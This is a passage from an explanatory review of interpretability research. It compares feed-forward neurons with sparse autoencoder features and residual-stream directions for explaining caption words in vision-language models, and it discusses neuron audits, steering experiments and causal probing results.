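| Sentences shown | Groups | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

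The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, and random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain both results partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction ends in a different cluster in each one.

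This is strong evidence against relying on top examples from one dataset, but weaker evidence against feed-forward neurons as units of explanation. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final vector for a token that stands for the whole sentence. They belong to the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean more than any other direction. In AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that individual units matched concepts much better than random directions did.

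The risk still applies to caption neurons, because researchers have tested most of them on ordinary photographs from COCO or ImageNet. A neuron that looks like a horse detector in those photographs might respond to something else in medical scans, charts or screenshots. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same concern about recent work on text neurons and proposes testing them on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

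### Why the neuron axes are not arbitrary

The main theoretical argument for using neurons as the unit of explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.4, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes, so the neurons' own axes have a special role in the computation, and researchers call them a privileged basis. This gives a reason to expect training to favour these axes over others, but it doesn't prove that each axis corresponds to a human concept.

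Arora, Wu and colleagues compared neurons directly with the features of sparse autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They used the text model Llama-3.1-8B and a grammar task, in which "The parents" should continue with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked the units on 300 sentence pairs, kept only the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their averages. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained on 40 new pairs. They also ran the reverse test, removing the top units and keeping the rest.

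About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. The neuron circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because the alternative was the feed-forward layer's output coordinates, not its neurons. In this test, circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger.

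The rest of the improvement came from a better attribution score, RelP. Like activation times gradient, RelP needs one backward pass, but it treats the model as linear around the current input. To do this, it holds the attention weights and the normalisation factor fixed, and halves the gradient wherever two terms are multiplied, as in a gated neuron. Researchers could use RelP on caption neurons, though it would miss any effect a neuron has on where later layers attend.

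Choosing between two verb forms is much simpler than choosing a noun for a picture. The test also measures how many units the model needs, not whether anyone can name them.

### Where the 90 percent estimate comes from

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons can be named. He counts the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as separate "neuron poles." From preliminary audits of the text model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

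The estimate is far higher than earlier ones. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model. He says an OpenAI project he started the same year found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. He also thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs are extensions of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

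The figure is easy to misread because a neuron with one job for positive activations and a different one for negative activations counts as two clean poles. If 90 percent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81 percent of neurons have two clean poles, and many of those may have two unrelated jobs. Cammarata also warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, his Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

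The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), runs more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that processes each token with only some of its feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the selected blocks to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other parts of the model were involved. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others.

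Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Predicted activations also repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at least where it is strongly active. However, random text is an easy comparison, like testing a horse neuron on horses and buses instead of horses and donkeys. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

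Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a prediction may involve too many of them for a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. OLMo-7B, which has as many feed-forward neurons as LLaVA-1.5-7B, needed about 105,000. These counts cover everything the model does at a token, so a single word may depend on far fewer neurons. Still, they fit the finding that removing a noun from GPT-J's captions took thousands of neurons.

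None of these figures comes from captions. Qwen3-32B doesn't accept pictures, and the tests by Tigges and colleagues use text. Cammarata found 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easily interpretable in an image classifier after improving its architecture, but a classifier has no language model that receives projected image features. In a captioning model, the projector can produce vectors unlike any that text produces, so a neuron with one function in text may have another at image tokens.

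### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) describes neuron L28.u2760 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which helps the model write "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", but the neuron's role is obvious from its contribution to the output.

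Researchers translated neurons' output weights into words with a method called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against the arrangement in the church example, where neuron 1 adds to both "horse" and "church" whenever it is active. The test could still miss a second concept too weak to appear in the translation. The 1 percent also isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90 percent, which is a share of poles rather than of sampled cases.

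These results matter for captions because caption neurons are interesting for the words they promote. If a neuron responds to horses in pictures and to riding in text but promotes "horse" in both cases, its output label is right even though a label based on its inputs would be incomplete. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it more reasonable to decode neurons from the middle of a model, although the evidence comes from text, not image tokens.

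The "John" neuron also shows that a list of a neuron's highest-scoring decoded tokens can miss the word it promotes. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, which reverse the sign of its output weights, so "John" would be among the lowest-scoring tokens. This problem can affect the gated neurons in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, but hardly affects the neurons in GPT-J. Researchers therefore need to record the sign of a neuron's activation before decoding it.

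Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A caption word might also depend on many neurons, with hundreds for animals, riding, fields and saddles each making "horse" slightly more likely. The explanation would then be a readable list of neurons instead of one neuron.

### What sparse autoencoders gain

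A sparse autoencoder tries to recover concepts that don't line up with neurons. It converts an activation vector v into a larger set of feature activations φ, then reconstructs v from them:

φ = σ(W_encᵀ(v − b)), v̂ = W_decᵀφ + b

The function σ keeps most features at zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error while either penalising or capping the number of active features. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder could learn three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and a church would activate only the third. The picture with a horse and a boat would still activate the church feature, because that feature can reconstruct (1, 1) alone, while the horse and boat features would both have to be active.

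Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder and measured how similar the pictures that activate each unit are. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity s of all pairs of pictures n and m, weighted by the unit's rescaled activations a on both:

MS = Σ a_n·a_m·s_nm / Σ a_n·a_m

The published formula divides by the number of pairs, which would limit a unit active on 1 percent of pictures to a score of at most about 0.0001. But the published scores reach 1, which only makes sense if the measure is a weighted average, as the researchers describe it.

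When people were asked which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one thing, they chose the set with the higher score 79.0 percent of the time, and 93.5 percent of the time when the scores were very different. The best original coordinate in each tested CLIP layer scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many features as CLIP had coordinates, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

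This comparison is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons, because the original units are again coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's final projection. The score also favours units that are usually inactive. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 on the same ten horse pictures. On the other 990, the first unit's activation is always 0, while the second's is 0 on one picture and 0.5 on the rest. If every pair of horse pictures has a similarity of 0.8 and every other pair has 0, the first unit scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.0003, although their top ten pictures are identical. The first unit is more selective, but a unit with a score near zero can still respond most strongly to a set of similar pictures.

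Pach and colleagues also used the features to control LLaVA-1.5-7B. They inserted an autoencoder after layer 22 of its image encoder and set one feature to a chosen value at every image token. When they gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a love poem, it wrote more about pencils as they raised a pencil feature. As they lowered a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still mentioned the strawberries and the cutting board.

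In a larger test, they asked for a one-word description and measured its CLIP similarity to the pictures that most activate the altered feature. With the white picture, the average rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of pictures and class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs averaged 0.185. The features influence the output, but they are altered before the language model receives the image, so the test doesn't show which neurons turn them into words.

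### What they cost

The most direct drawback of using autoencoder features instead of neurons is lost information. Pach and colleagues' autoencoder reproduced 31.3 percent of the variation in CLIP's activations with at most one active feature, 66.8 percent with 20, and 74.9 percent with 50. Features were more selective when fewer were active, so better labels came with a worse reconstruction. At the researchers' preferred setting of 20, a third of the variation was missing, and some of it may matter for captions. Neurons have no such error, because the layer's output is exactly the sum of their contributions.

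In their grammar test, Arora and colleagues allowed an autoencoder circuit to include the whole reconstruction error as one unit, so the circuit could work partly through a term that nobody can interpret. They also mention two faults of learned features. A concept can split into several features, and a specific feature can absorb cases that a more general one should cover. For example, an "animal" feature might be inactive for horses because a "horse" feature is active instead.

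The choice of autoencoder can determine whether a feature seems to connect pictures with text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on representations of COCO images and captions from CLIP and three similar models. Standard autoencoders mostly learned separate features for images and text. Another type, which selects features with an algorithm called matching pursuit, learned many that respond to both. The underlying models were the same, so the lack of shared features in one autoencoder isn't good evidence that the model lacks shared concepts.

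The choice of tokens also matters inside the language model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts text autoencoders to the language models of LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5, using activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. The paper describes text tokens as the best choice for comparing a multimodal model with its original text model, because training on image tokens rotates the features further from their original directions. But an autoencoder trained only on text tokens has not been trained to reconstruct image tokens, and GPT-J's horse neuron acts at image tokens.

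Researchers already use autoencoder features to correct vision-language models. *Dr. No* (2026) uses them to make a model decline questions that can't be answered from the picture, and describes an earlier method, SAVE, that reduces mentions of objects that aren't in the picture. *NeuronEye* points out that SAVE chooses its features in advance and applies the same ones for every question. A fixed change like this might keep an imagined horse out of one caption but also remove a real horse from another.

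Nobody appears to have compared feed-forward neurons with autoencoder features on captions, either for finding the units behind a word or for changing the word. The nearest evidence on steering comes from text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

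A third option is to use any direction in the residual stream, whether or not an autoencoder found it, though directions can be ambiguous too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. So a direction that makes LLaVA write "pencil" at one strength may not represent pencils at another.

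### Objects, emotions and abstract ideas

The best unit may depend on the word. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared four kinds of visual concept in six models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3. For each concept, they averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last position across 100 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. They then added this average difference to one layer at a time while the model processed another input, and GPT-4o judged whether the concept appeared in the output.

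To measure how widely the effect was spread, they used an index that is close to 0 if a concept works in only a few layers and 1 if it works equally well in all of them. The table gives averages for the six models:

| Concept | Example | Success rate at the best layer | Spread of success | Spread of effect on the word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | cat | 58.7% | 0.071 | 0.932 |
| Visual style | cartoon | 25.7% | 0.338 | 0.965 |
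| Emotion | happiness | 75.4% | 0.341 | 0.899 |
| Abstract concept | justice | 25.3% | 0.429 | 0.942 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects in specific layers and distribute abstract concepts across the network. The success rates support this, but the logits hardly do, because a vector for an object changed the logit of its word about as evenly across layers as a vector for an abstract concept did. Information about an object may therefore be available in many layers, only a few of which are suitable for making the model write the word.

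Differences in the pictures may also have contributed. The researchers used edited pairs in which only the object was missing, but for abstract concepts they compared separate photographs of opposites, such as peace and war, which differ in many other ways. The object vectors therefore probably reflect fewer unrelated differences, which could make their effects look more specific. Repeating the experiment with separate photographs of cats and of scenes without cats would show how much this matters.

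Even for objects, the best layer to steer varied. In Gemma 3 4B, it was layer 19 for some objects and layer 33, close to the output, for others. The researchers found no clear difference in meaning between the two groups. They steered the residual stream as a whole, so a concept concentrated in one layer could still depend on thousands of neurons there. Their suggestion that feed-forward layers store objects as keys and values is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

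Concrete nouns such as "horse" and "church" are therefore the best candidates for explanations based on a few neurons, and researchers have found the clearest examples for them. Words such as "peaceful" or "dangerous" probably need explanations that cover more layers. Emotion words are harder to classify, because their vectors had the highest success rate but worked in more layers than those for objects. They may also differ from one another, since CLIP has dedicated neurons for only some emotions.
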